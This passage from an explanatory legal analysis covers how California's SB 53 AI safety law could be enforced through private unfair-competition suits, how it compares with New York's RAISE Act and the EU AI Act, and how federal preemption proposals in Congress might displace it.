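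Private groups are also trying the unfair competition law that California used. In November 2026, four nonprofits sought court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private parties can bring such claims if they have lost money or property because of an unlawful or unfair practice, so a plaintiff might try to use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which would help the plaintiff, but a company could reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of frameworks to the attorney general.

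Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to produce comparable frameworks. The underlying AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which could be thousands of times larger than California's maximum for a single violation.

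Congress could still displace SB 53, which yields to any federal law that conflicts with and preempts it. It also yields to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it, so an agreement with the Pentagon could override part of a developer's duty. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators also want to override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

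Neither proposal had become law by mid-November. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House has persuaded OpenAI and other developers to promise stronger internal oversight and independent audits, but Duball describes that agreement as nonbinding. The agreement leaves SB 53 in force, and a company that copied the promise of audits into its Californian framework would have to keep that promise or formally change it.

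The Senate's approach could be better for the public, because a regulator that can block a model has far more power than one that can only seek a $1 million penalty. Whether it would be better for Joan depends on how Congress replaces her anonymous channel and her right to sue over retaliation.
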